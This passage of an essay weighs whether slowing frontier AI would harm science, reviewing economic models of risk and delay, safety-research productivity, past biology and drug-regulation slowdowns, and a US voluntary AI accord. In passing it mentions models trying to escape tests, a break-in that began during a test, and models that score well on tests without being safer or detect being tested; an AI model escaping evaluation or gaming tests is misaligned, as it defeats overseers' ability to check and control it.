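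A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a different objection, that Amodei and others are predicting what future AI will do, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor discuss models very like those of July 2025. The autumn's theorems support the objection, though Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs. That answer would be weaker in medicine, because patients would gladly take a safe and effective drug even if nobody knew how it worked.

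AI may speed up science only after a long delay. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman compares AI to earlier technologies that took years to raise productivity. American companies bought computers throughout the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity growth did not pick up clearly until the mid-1990s, after many of them had reorganised their work. If laboratories need a similar period to adjust, they could use a pause in new releases to learn how to use existing models.

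Slowing frontier AI development would not reduce the flood of papers, however, because researchers can write them with existing models. Journals and universities would have to deal with the flood themselves, by checking more code and data and giving scientists less credit for the number of papers they publish.

Several findings would count against the fear that AI slows science. Experiments from a random sample of AI-assisted papers might replicate at least as often as those from other papers. Scientists who use AI might begin to open more new topics than their colleagues do. In medicine, the most telling sign would be a rise in the share of drugs that pass phase 2 trials, where AI has so far made little visible difference. That share could start to change within a few years, long before anyone could count the lives the new drugs had saved.

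## Whether extra time would make AI safer

Nobody has measured how much safer a year of extra work would make AI, and much of the dispute depends on the answer. A slowdown would make patients wait longer for treatments, for no benefit if it doesn't lower the risk from AI. But if it lowers the risk of extinction even slightly, it could save more lives than are lost to the delay.

Suppose that launching advanced AI today would carry a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that a successful launch would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million annual deaths. A year's delay would then lead to about 6 million more deaths. The table compares a year of productive safety work, which removes a tenth of the risk, with a year of unproductive work, which removes one two-hundredth of it.

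| | Productive safety work | Unproductive safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Risk after a year's wait | 9% | 9.95% |
| Lives saved on average by the lower risk | 80 million | 4 million |
| Lives lost because treatments come later | 6 million | 6 million |
| Overall effect of waiting | 74 million saved | 2 million lost |

The unproductive programme would break even if it removed 0.75% of the risk instead of 0.5%. The productive one removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so its yearly gain shrinks, but in this example the gain exceeds the loss from delay for 25 years. If AI would prevent every death, the gain would exceed the loss for only three years.

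Waiting can also be dangerous. If the AI already in use had a 0.1% chance each year of causing extinction, and a successful launch would end that danger, a year's wait would cause another 8 million deaths on average. The productive programme would still save 66 million lives overall, while the unproductive one would cause a net loss of 10 million.

Economists have studied the same trade-off in more detail. Their conclusions differ mainly because they disagree about where the danger comes from and how people learn about it.

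### How much risk is AI worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, leaves safety research out and works out how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises the average person's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. People should keep using it as long as

annual risk × value of a year of life < annual growth.

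Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. The left side therefore starts at 6%, which is less than 10%, and people should use the AI. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less need of extra money, and they should stop using the AI when it reaches ten.

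How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Benefit from each doubling of consumption | How long to use the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as from the previous doubling | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half as much | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| A quarter as much | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If the annual risk were 2%, the left side would start at 12% and people should not use the AI at all, whichever row is right. Jones made up both risks to illustrate the point.

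He finds the first row unappealing, and much of economics assumes that extra consumption loses value faster than it does in that row. In the second row, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than an average American's year today.

In a second model, all the risk comes at launch, and consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI. Jones also lets AI halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

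| Benefit from each doubling of consumption | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as from the previous doubling | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer life justifies much more risk than wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. So the case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on medicine. An AI that made everyone rich and settled every open conjecture, but cured nobody, would be worth only a small risk unless people valued wealth or knowledge far more than Jones assumes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) contains a similar result for a risk that builds up as the economy grows. If extra consumption loses value quickly, people should tolerate very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

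Concern for future generations can raise or lower the risk Jones finds acceptable. If AI brings only wealth, caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because every later generation would live longer too.

That last figure is misleading about when to launch AI, because Jones compares launching it with never launching it. If people launched it 20 years later, almost all the same future generations would still get the longer lives. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait until safety work stops lowering the risk. An online post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the length of a pause to his model. Its author later found an error in the code, and the corrected version favours a pause in some cases.

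### When going faster lowers the risk

Jones assumes that people who don't use the AI are safe from extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assume instead that the world is already in danger, for example from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Each level of technology has its own yearly risk, and

total risk = the sum, over all levels, of yearly risk × years spent at that level.

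Suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous stage in which the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year. The total chance is about 18% if the stage lasts 20 years and about 10% if it lasts 10. In this case, faster progress reduces the danger because people are exposed to it for less time.

This works only if the world eventually becomes safer. If some yearly risk always remained, a catastrophe would come sooner or later at any speed. But stopping wouldn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924, when the yearly risk may have been much lower. People would then live through the 20th century's nuclear standoffs again, and if they kept repeating the century, one standoff would presumably end in disaster.

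They also argue that the danger may fall as people get richer, because richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. The yearly risk can then rise at first and fall later. In one simulation, the world has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run, and jumping ahead by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In the December 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero and may be high.

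This is a good argument against slowing all technology, but a weaker one against slowing AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider speeding up every technology equally, including protective ones, whereas supporters of pacing would slow AI capabilities and let safety research continue. In one of the paper's examples, protective measures improve on a fixed timetable that faster technology doesn't change, and speeding up technology can then reduce the chance of long-run survival to zero. Laws and international agreements may well improve on such a timetable.

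The danger may also come from building something new rather than from living with it. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. If each new system carries its own fixed risk, building ten in one year is as dangerous as building them over ten years. Going slowly then helps only if people use the time to make the next system safer, or if building several systems at once is more dangerous than building one after another.

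### Learning from use and learning from waiting

People could also use the extra time to find out whether AI is harmful. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that they may learn this faster by using it. In his two-period model, AI brings a benefit in each period but may also do damage greater than that benefit. He assumes that people can discover the damage only by using AI, and that wider use makes them more likely to notice it.

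If people can stop using AI once they discover harm, they should adopt it fully when

b − pd + δ(1 − p)b > 0,

where δ is the weight they give to the second period. Suppose the damage is three times the benefit and both periods count equally. Without any chance to learn, people should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 33%. With the chance to learn and stop, they should adopt it at any probability below 50%, because one bad period may be worth the information. (The January 2024 draft prints a higher threshold, apparently through a sign error, but 50% follows from Gans's own expression for the payoff.)

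The result is very different if people can't stop. With the same numbers, they should adopt AI fully only if the probability of harm is below 20%. At somewhat higher probabilities, Gans says they should begin with limited use and expand it if nothing goes wrong.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) favour gradual adoption. In their model, people learn about the risks over time whether or not they use the technology, so they can wait for that information instead of suffering damage to get it.

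Both approaches are right about some harms. Cheating in schools and errors in medical software appear mainly when many people use AI, and people can often correct them. Loss of control is a harm that people can't reverse. This supports letting scientists use existing models widely while companies build stronger ones slowly.

### A speed limit that responds to evidence

In practice people learn in both ways. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, and that can't scale it back down. A regulator wants to control the company but is unsure of three things:

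- whether the technology is good or harmful
- how the company learns about it, and so what the company knows that the regulator doesn't
- how far the company's interests differ from everyone else's, since it may gain more from success or suffer less from failure.

The best rule in their model is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with the information it has, and updates the cap as new evidence arrives. The company may scale up more slowly without penalty.

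For example, a regulator might let a company double the size of its largest training run this year. If the resulting model behaved well and outside research was reassuring, the regulator could allow a larger increase next year. If the model tried to escape from its tests, the regulator could keep the limit where it was.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better result in the worst case than a speed limit. The company in their model is always at least as keen to go fast as society is. So if it chooses to stay below the limit, it has probably learned something worrying, and everyone benefits from its caution. They also prove that, among rules with this worst-case guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

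The result still holds if people use the time to make the technology safer as well as to learn about it. In that version, a harmful technology can become safe over time, but is less likely to do so once it has reached a large scale.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule has no deadline. If the evidence stays bad, the limit can stay where it is for as long as their model runs, so scientists couldn't be sure when the next AI system would arrive. They also leave out rival companies and countries, which are the usual reason for wanting a deadline, and they don't calculate how fast AI should go. Amodei's 60 to 90 day waiting period is a cruder speed limit, though it would become more like theirs if an agency adjusted the wait based on test results.

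### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for progress

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that the regulator does face a deadline. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay each level of capability by no more than 12 months compared with full-speed development, which represents the time a rival would need to catch up. The regulator has to choose a rule without knowing how productive safety research is.

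Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. In these estimates, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan also cites much lower estimates of that risk, including the 5% to 10% that the typical AI researcher gave in surveys.

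Under these assumptions, the last model would be about 57 times too dangerous for the ceiling, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even if a company used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take about three months:

5.8 halvings × 2.9 months ≈ 17 months.

The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take about 34 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule. Keeping both might be possible if productivity were at least 57% of his assumed level.

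Gan's solution is for the company to work only on safety for a year and then follow its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so following the path then takes an eighth of the company's computing instead of half. If the company uses the other seven-eighths for safety, it can keep both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

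This plan would greatly harm scientists' work, because customers would get no AI services for 30 months. A biologist who relied on a company's model would lose it for that time, whereas a pause on new models alone would let her keep it. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, a less strict plan would be enough. Under it, the company would work only on safety for seven and a half months, and customers would lose about half the value of AI services over the first two years.

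The ceiling is also high enough to allow a risk of nearly 5% a month across three companies. If the risk stayed at that level for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The chance under Gan's plan is much lower because the monthly risk stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

A regulator that can't meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline has to relax one. If it keeps the ceiling, development is delayed by 25 months when safety research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months when it is a quarter as productive. If it keeps the deadline, the risk rises. Gan treats the deadline as fixed and doesn't say which of the two the regulator should relax. That choice depends on how dangerous it would be for a rival to take the lead.

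### When another month of waiting stops helping

Gan also gives a formula for the value of a short pause:

value of a month = share of future danger that a month's research removes × danger still ahead − danger of waiting for that month.

Early pauses do best on this test. In his example, a month of research removes about 8% of all later danger. When AI can first automate software engineering, nearly all the danger is still to come and the current model is fairly safe, so a month's pause is very valuable. Nearly 16 months later, the current model is so dangerous that pausing while it stays in use raises the total risk.

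A slowdown can do harm if safety research achieves nothing. The AI Futures Project's rule setting minimum shares of computing for customers and safety would then raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because dangerous models would stay in use longer. A 21-month version of the project's rule that only older models may help with AI research would raise the chance by about 17 points.

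A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the chance by nearly five percentage points, because the company would restart with much more computing power and pass quickly through the most dangerous stages. But critics of a pause fear this same rapid catch-up, and it lowers the risk only if moving twice as fast is no more than twice as dangerous.

Companies can also do more safety research without delaying new models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a company takes the extra computing from its customers and none from capability research. Customers lose AI services worth about two months of normal use, spread over the 18 months. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting estimate. Scientists would get each new model on time but could use it less.

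Extra computing is a poor substitute for extra time in Gan's models. He assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing, and that the other half gains less and less from each extra chip. Raising safety's share of computing from 5% to 100% therefore makes safety learning only 2.7 times as fast. If he is wrong and safety researchers mainly lack chips, companies could get much of the benefit of a slowdown by giving them more chips.

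### How productive is safety research?

Gan assumes fast progress. Removing 8.3% of the danger each month would remove 64% of it in a year, whereas many of Bostrom's calculations assume that a year's work removes 10%. As a monthly rate, Bostrom's figure is about a tenth of Gan's, far below the minimum a regulator would need to keep both promises. Both figures are assumptions, and the gap between them shows how little is known about how quickly the danger can be reduced.

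Researchers can measure how a model behaves in tests, and some results are encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' misbehaviour to about zero in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas, even though advising someone on a dilemma is a very different task from facing one. Training on stories about well-behaved AI also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why.

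In the same study, however, training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their test scores but not the results of separate audits. A company could spend an extra year on such training and end up with much better scores but a model that was hardly any safer.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic in December 2026. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May study, which found that only some training methods carry over to new situations.

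Poor generalisation could make extra time much less useful. Suppose half the danger comes from situations like those in the tests, and half from situations that nobody has thought to test. If a year's work removed 90% of the danger in the first kind and none in the second, the total danger would fall by 45%. More years of the same work could never quite halve it, and Gan's ceiling requires researchers to halve it nearly six times.

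OpenAI's recent models also suggest that progress is uneven. Astra kept to its authorised target far better than an older model had, but OpenAI shelved the planned GPT-6.1 Astra because of its alignment test results. Astra's improvement may not have come from safety research, and developers can't count on keeping it in the next model.

There is good evidence that safety researchers can change how models behave within months, but nobody yet knows whether, or by how much, this lowers the chance of catastrophe. Better evidence would come from models that behaved well in situations their developers had not prepared for, especially without detecting that they were being tested.

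### Does safety research need the newest models?

Amodei and Bostrom both argue that safety researchers learn much more from stronger models. If so, a halt could deprive researchers of the models they most need to study. Some dangerous behaviour may not appear in weaker models at all.

But older models are still useful. Kutasov and colleagues got their results from them, and researchers can check later whether the same methods work on newer ones. Researchers have not yet explained why training generalises poorly in existing models, so they have plenty to study without better ones.

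Gan tested how much this argument matters by calculating the best time to begin a 12-month pause. The table shows how much the pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75%. "At once" means as soon as AI can fully automate software engineering.

| Productivity of safety research as models improve | Earlier safety knowledge that still works on the final model | Best time to begin | Fall if the pause begins at once | Fall if it begins at the best time |
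|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | All | At once | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | All | At once | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Stays the same | Half | After 2.1 months | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | Half | After 9.2 months | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting for better models makes a noticeable difference only in the last row, where those models make research more productive and old knowledge loses much of its value. Lindsey's remarks make that case more plausible, since methods that fail in new situations may also fail on new models. Even in that case, starting at once achieves more than nine-tenths of the benefit.

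Gan doesn't model the period before AI can automate software engineering, so these figures don't show whether companies should pause that early. Today's models might be too weak for researchers to learn what they need to know from them.

Amodei's waiting period avoids part of the problem, because safety researchers could study each new model before anyone used it to build the next one.

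## What earlier slowdowns did to science

People have often held back valuable technologies because they thought them dangerous or wrong. Grace lists nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering among those that have advanced much more slowly than they could have. Her list is good evidence that people can restrain a profitable technology, but it doesn't show how much the restraint harmed science. Four cases from biology and medicine give some evidence on that, although nobody can be sure what scientists would otherwise have discovered.

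### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. A worried colleague called him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

New enzymes soon made it much easier to join DNA. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that spliced genes from animal viruses into DNA that could copy itself. The committee feared that altered microbes might escape and spread disease. The moratorium was voluntary, but Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists observed it universally.

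The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how they also developed the idea of "biological containment", using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, adopted the conference's provisional rules the next day and issued full guidelines in 1976.

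The field then grew quickly. Genentech, the first big genetic engineering company, opened in 1976, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria. Useful products still took longer than scientists had predicted. Berg attributes the delay to the unexpected difficulty of manipulating genes, not to the rules.

The guidelines probably harmed science more than the moratorium did. They required high-security laboratories for some experiments, and such laboratories were scarce. Scientists at a 1977 conference dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous germ, but the NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the call for a moratorium, but at Asilomar he wanted it lifted without the detailed restrictions that others proposed.

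Most of the organisers thought the rules were worth the delay to research. In *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995), Berg and Singer argue that scientists' openness helped them avoid restrictive national laws and get rules that officials could loosen as evidence came in. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught some of them. But Berg and Singer were judging their own work, and they don't estimate how much research the rules delayed.

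The danger also turned out to be tiny or non-existent. Scientists have done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a field can thrive after a short halt, but it can't show that a halt prevents disasters.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. Federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and a dangerous flu virus that year, and officials wanted time to review the risks. They expected the review to take 12 months, according to HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014). It took 38 months, and NIH ended the pause with its *Notice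 Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

The pause affected 21 projects, 10 of which later received exemptions (Scientific American, *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*). It interrupted efforts to develop a small animal for studying MERS, a disease that had recently emerged in the Middle East (KBIA, 2014). NIH director Francis Collins said the 11 projects without exemptions were "probably obsolete" by the time it ended (Newser, *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*). But HHS later approved two bird flu projects that the pause had stopped, and they received funding in 2019.

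The pause also held up research it was never meant to cover. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes a virologist whose work on ordinary seasonal flu stopped, possibly because reviewers misunderstood it. In 2017, police confiscated a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses from another virologist, Seema Lakdawala. She said her university eventually accepted that the viruses weren't dangerous, but she has avoided risky topics since. Perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do the most dangerous experiments, so the pause may have disrupted more harmless projects than dangerous ones.

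Scientists still disagree about how much the pause harmed research. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the most controversial bird flu studies, said his team had found mutations that might help the virus adapt to mammals but could not test them in live virus. He also thinks such research had already shown that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccine. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health that the experiments had added only modest knowledge and done almost nothing to prepare the world for pandemics.

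Lipsitch's best evidence is a mutation that makes flu resistant to a drug. The mutation crippled the virus in the laboratory, so it looked harmless, but it became an advantage as the virus evolved in the wild. If a mutation's effects vary this much between strains, a laboratory study of one strain is a poor guide to the next pandemic. That weakens the case for using the research to make predictions, though the research could still teach biologists how flu works.

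The delay gave the government a 1,000-page study of risks and benefits and a formal review for the riskiest proposals. No one can say whether the pause prevented an accident. The review could be very slow. One team told Undark that it applied in February 2022 to study mutations in the COVID-19 virus and was turned down in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

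Restrictions later became much tighter, largely because many people suspected COVID-19 had come from a laboratory. After an executive order in May 2025, NIH (2025) ended support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in countries of concern and in other countries without adequate oversight. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a policy announced in July 2026 ends all federal support for such work. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make the United States less able to respond to outbreaks.

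The biologists of 1974 warned about the risks of their own work, and Berg thinks this earned them the public's trust. Many virologists opposed the 2014 pause, and The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* recounts how they had lost their influence over policy by the time Donald Trump returned to office. A pandemic that killed millions may explain most of that difference, but the contrast still suggests that AI companies could keep more of their freedom by slowing down before the public forces them to.

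### Stricter drug rules after 1962

American drug law changed after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies abroad. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept it off the American market because she thought its maker had not tested it enough. But companies could still give doctors unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets, and ten deformed babies were born to women who took them early in pregnancy.

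Before 1962 a company had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. A law passed that year also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and let the FDA stop or change trials in people. The law was meant to make patients safer and reduce the money they wasted on useless medicines.

The economist Sam Peltzman thought that the law did more harm than good. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973), he counted drugs whose active chemical had never been on sale before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit an equation of the form

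new drugs in a year = a + b × prescriptions + c × spending on doctors − k × drugs already introduced.

The equation uses the logarithms of prescriptions and spending from about two years earlier, because a drug took about that long to develop. For the years after 1962, it predicts about 41 new drugs a year. Peltzman therefore blamed the law for the entire fall of 25 a year.

He also looked for signs that the remaining drugs were better. If companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims, he reasoned, demand for a new drug should drop as doctors learned the truth. He found little drop over a drug's first four years, either before or after 1962, and concluded that there had been few useless drugs for the law to remove. Seidman summarises his estimates of the yearly effects:

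| Effect on consumers | Yearly value |
|---|---|
| Less money spent on ineffective drugs | $100 million gained |
| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | $300–400 million lost |
| Less competition and higher prices | $50 million lost |
| Overall | $250–350 million lost |

Peltzman's method has serious weaknesses. He estimated four numbers from only 15 yearly observations. Introductions had also already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. His equation accounts for that fall, but he fitted it to those same years, so the match is weak evidence that it would predict the next decade correctly.

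A comparison with Britain suggests a somewhat smaller effect. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, and 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. If American introductions would otherwise have kept pace with Britain's, the law cut them by about 54%, compared with the 66% that Peltzman's equation implies for the later period. Peltzman thought the British comparison understated the harm, because the law may have led companies that sold in both countries to drop some drugs in both.

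His test of quality is less convincing. Seidman notes that doctors generally can't learn much about a drug from experience without large controlled experiments, and that they relied heavily on information from manufacturers. Doctors may therefore have kept prescribing useless drugs for years, in which case steady demand for a drug is weak evidence that it worked.

The 1973 paper also leaves out safety. In a longer study, Peltzman compared the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major treatments. Seidman calls this analysis "highly speculative", because nobody knew how many disasters the law would prevent. The Cato Institute (2024), a think tank that favours less regulation, quotes two drug researchers who believe the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market. Even if they are right, thalidomide reached American patients through research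 use, and the law did put controls on that.

Regulators can also move faster when a delay would be unusually harmful. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the quick approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Permanent rules may do less damage if officials can relax them in an emergency.

### When an accident does the damage

Going too fast can also set a field back. Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had an inherited disease that stopped his liver from clearing ammonia properly. Diet and medicine kept the disease under control. In September 1999 he volunteered for a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where researchers injected him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. The virus set off a massive immune reaction, and he died four days later.

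The FDA found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and that the consent form left out the deaths of monkeys given high doses of a similar virus. In January 2000 the agency stopped all the institute's gene therapy trials in people. Many investors and researchers lost interest in the field.

In 2002 and 2003, doctors in France discovered leukaemia in children whose immune disorder they had treated with a different kind of virus, and regulators halted similar trials. The United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until December 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger's death. His death can't explain the whole delay, because the early viruses were crude and the leukaemia cases would probably have happened anyway. Researchers also used the time to find better viruses. The laboratory of James Wilson, who had directed the Pennsylvania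 institute, discovered one that now carries a treatment for a fatal muscle-wasting disease in babies.

If the researchers had stopped to investigate the earlier side effects, they might have delayed one trial by a few months. The accident set the whole field back much further. An AI disaster could likewise lead governments to ban research that a slower, more careful company could have continued. But a slowdown protects a field this way only if people use the time to act on warning signs, which the Pennsylvania team failed to do.

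### How closely these cases resemble AI

| Case | Length of the restraint | Who had to hold back | Commercial pressure | Could people test the danger on a small scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months, then strict rules until late 1978 | Biologists in many countries, mostly with public funding | Weak at first | Yes, with weakened bacteria in secure laboratories |
| Gain-of-function research | 38 months | Researchers with US government money | Weak | Only partly |
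| Drug rules | Permanent | Every company selling new drugs in America | Strong | Yes, in animals and then in trials, though these can miss rare harms |
| Gene therapy | Months to years, after accidents | One institute, then trials with similar viruses | Moderate | Yes, in animals and then in a few patients |
| Frontier AI | From 14 days to decades, depending on the proposal | A few companies, mainly in America and China | Very strong | Only partly |

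Anthropic's six-week training delay and Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days are shorter than the seven-month genetics moratorium of 1974, which did no obvious lasting harm to biology. But AI is moving much faster than genetics was, so seven months without better models could postpone far more discoveries. Halts can also overrun. A six-month AI pause would last 19 months if it overran in the same proportion as the gain-of-function pause. None of these cases shows what a complete halt of several decades would do. The drug rules have lasted that long, but they let companies keep developing drugs.

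A halt to frontier AI development should in one respect be easier to arrange than the biologists' halt in 1974, because so few companies build frontier models. But the biologists depended mostly on public money, which gave governments an easy way to enforce the rules that followed. AI companies pay for their own research, so the US government would need new laws to stop them, and it would need China's agreement to stop Chinese companies.

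**Commercial pressure.** Berg himself doubted that another Asilomar would work where economic self-interest is strong. Drug regulation is a better model here, because it has restrained a rich industry for decades. It works largely because companies can't sell a drug without approval. But an AI company can profit from a model without releasing it, by using it to build the next one, so a law that covered only releases would miss much of the danger.

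The experiments that worried the scientists at Asilomar were also the ones that could show whether the danger was real. Researchers did them in secure laboratories with weakened bacteria, and the results allowed officials to relax the rules. The danger is harder to assess in virology, because nobody can safely test whether an altered virus would cause a pandemic.

AI developers can run small tests too, but the July break-in began during one, and good results are weak evidence of how a model would behave with real power. Regulators would therefore find it harder to gather the kind of evidence that led to looser restrictions on recombinant DNA research, and a halt that depended on such evidence could last much longer.

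## How governments have weighed speed against control

American, Chinese, British and European authorities have all promoted AI for science and called for safety checks, but so far none has limited how fast companies may improve their models.

### The United States: a science programme and a voluntary accord

On 24 November 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI. He told the Department of Energy to build a platform combining the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models for research. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. The mission's priority fields include biotechnology, nuclear energy and quantum science.

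Trump compared the programme to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A year earlier, a commission that advises Congress on China had proposed a Manhattan Project with a different aim (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). The commission wanted the United States to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match or exceed the most competent people at every kind of thinking.

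The Genesis Mission is closer to the idea of redirecting AI towards science. Much of it depends on public data and public computers, so the government could continue it while slowing the frontier companies. But Trump has pursued it alongside the race for stronger general models, not instead of it.

His administration's main response to the safety failures of 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is simply his preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, so the accord covers today's models. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agrees to four layers of checks:

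1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer applies during training, so it should cover unreleased models like the one behind OpenAI's October theorems. But each company designs its own controls, and the outside evaluator judges only whether they are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that worked as designed. Unlike Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, the accord lets the company and its auditor set the terms of access.

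None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, and the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. They already disagree about how much remains to be done. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

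Trump did appeal to AI's benefits that day, saying it would eclipse the Industrial Revolution and promising not to "stifle" it. But his main argument against slowing down is that China would catch up. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he means this, evidence that a slowdown would do little harm to medicine would not change his mind, though an agreement that also slowed China might.

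### China: fear of losing control, and suspicion of American motives

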